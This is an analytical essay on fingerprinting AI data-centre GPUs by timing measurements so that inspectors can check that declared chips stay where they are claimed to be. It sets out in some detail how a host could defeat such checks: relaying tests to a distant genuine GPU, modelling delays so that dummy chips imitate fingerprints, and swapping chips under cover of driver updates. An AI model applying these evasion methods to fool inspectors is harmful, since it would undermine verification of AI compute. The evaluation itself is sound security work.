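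How well timing maps can tell chips apart depends on why the maps differ. The cause could be random variation in manufacturing, or it could be that the factory switched off different units in each chip. The L40's design has 144 units, of which 142 work, so there are 144 × 143/2 = 10,296 possible pairs of disabled units. If the choice of pair explains most of the difference between maps, many chips among tens of thousands of L40s would share a pattern, and only the finer manufacturing variation could separate them. A state that makes its own processors might also switch off the same two units in a declared chip and an undeclared one to make them more alike.

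Alpay and Alpay combined their maps with a location check that was far more precise than the long race. They used 169 measuring stations worldwide and discarded one that reported an impossible time. With the rest, they placed a rented B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, within 44 km of its claimed site and ruled out all eleven false sites they tried. The nearest station received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine was at most 79 km away from it.

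Those replies came from a network connection on the host's machine, not from the GPU. A stand-in at the declared site could therefore answer the timing messages itself, pass the mapping program to the real GPU in another country and return the genuine map. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents relaying because a stand-in could not reproduce the enrolled GPU's map, but a stand-in that relays the program does not need to reproduce it. Their certificate ties the map and the network times together with a hash, which stops anyone from altering them later but does not prove that they came from the same building. This is the separated check that a stolen key could defeat, except that here the host does not need the key.

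### How hard is the race to predict?

A host can replay a fixed map as easily as a serial number. An inspector might ask about parts of the memory that were not in the original map, but the delays follow a simple pattern. Alpay and Başaran found that most of the variation on the L40 fits

L = μ + a + b

where L is the delay, μ is the average for the whole chip, a depends only on the unit and b only on the part of the memory. This accounts for 87 per cent of the variation. Adding one more term, which multiplies a second number for the unit by a second number for the memory, raises the figure to 98 per cent. About 800 numbers therefore come close to reproducing all 36,352 delays in the map.

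That is uncomfortably similar to the arbiter PUF, whose 65 weights determined all its answers. The counter race should be harder to predict than the delays of units that fetch data one at a time, because many units compete at once and a tiny difference can decide which of two reaches the counter first. But a host can work out from the seed exactly which threads will run and how long each will wait, so only the hardware's contribution is unknown. Every H200 shares some of that contribution, so a host that uses another H200 as the dummy could run the race on it and train software to correct the parts that differ.

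The host could collect plenty of data for this. At 2.9 seconds a run, it could complete almost 11 million runs in a year on a processor it legally owns, before moving it. The imitation could be as noisy as a genuine run, but it would have to finish within about 2.9 seconds, which limits how elaborate the simulation can be, though the dummy could use other computers beside it.

Tee and Happel accept that their scheme is secure only if nobody can do this, and say that proving it would probably take several rounds of attack and redesign. They did not report an attack of their own. No published work shows that the race is easy to imitate, but that doesn't mean it is hard, since some strong PUFs also looked safe until researchers attacked them properly.

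### What ten years might change

Even if nobody attacks the system, the enrolled processor has to keep passing the fingerprint check. Tee and Happel had not yet tested whether their fingerprints survive transport, a loss of power or a wide range of temperatures. Laor and colleagues tested only between 26.4 and 37°C and did not control the voltage. None of these studies followed an AI processor for more than a few hours, but the host may use it heavily for years. Ageing may slow some units more than others, which could change the order in which they finish.

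Software changes could be just as troublesome. DrawnApart's accuracy dropped after a browser update changed the layers between the script and the hardware. A data centre's GPUs also depend on drivers and firmware, the software built into the hardware, and their owners have to update both to fix security flaws. An update might change the order in which threads start or how long the race takes.

Tee and Happel suggest correcting for such changes or enrolling each processor under a range of conditions. Enrolling under a range of conditions would work for temperature, which the inspector can vary before the sale, but not for future drivers. The inspector could enrol the processors again after an update, but the host would have them by then and could present a different processor for the new reading. Every later check would then accept the substitute. To prevent this, the inspector would need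 to watch the processors from the last successful check under the old software to the first reading under the new software. A host could also move chips and blame the failed checks on an update.

A cloud company could answer many of these questions fairly cheaply by running the race on thousands of processors of one model and repeating it after restarts, repairs and updates. Two or three years of readings would show whether the fingerprints drift at all and how many processors have similar fingerprints, though not how a chip behaves after ten years. Testing whether the fingerprints can be forged would take longer and, as Tee and Happel note, would benefit from Nvidia's private knowledge of how its GPUs work.

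### Keeping other tests in reserve

Tee and Happel propose countering the risk of simulation by developing many different fingerprinting functions. They argue that a host is unlikely to defeat all of them, and that even a host that had defeated every function it knew about would worry that the next check might use a new one.

The idea has some value as a deterrent. A host that has replaced 10,000 processors with dummies can't secretly test its software against a function it has never seen, and the first surprise function could expose all the dummies at once. The host would have to prepare for that unknown function before moving any chips. Because an inspector needs only one successful surprise, it would not have to use a new function at every check.

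A function is useful only if the inspector has an earlier reading to compare with, so the whole reserve of functions must exist before the chips reach the host. Enrolling a hundred functions with fifty seeds each, at eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, would occupy each processor for about 32 hours. The inspector must keep both the functions and the readings secret throughout. If the host owns the factory, it could record the functions as they run during enrolment, unless the inspector uses equipment that the host does not control.

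Each function also surprises the host only once, because the host's processor has to run the code and the host can save a copy to study before the next check. The inspector can still keep using the function with new seeds until someone learns to imitate it.

The functions may not be fully independent. If they all measure the same delays between the units and the memory, a host with a good model of those delays could answer a function it has never seen. Ten versions of the counter race would then add much less protection than one race and one test that depends on an unrelated property of the chip. Tee and Happel developed their function by trial and error, without understanding in detail what happens inside the GPU, so it would be hard for them to tell which functions are truly different.

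A reserve also does little against a host that relays the question to the genuine processor. That processor will answer new functions as correctly as old ones, and if it can run a little faster than it did at enrolment, the time saved will hide the delay of relaying the question over thousands of kilometres. The host has no time to write better code for a new function, but could still shorten its running time by raising the clock speed. Before building up a large reserve, it would make more sense to find a short race whose running time the host can hardly change.
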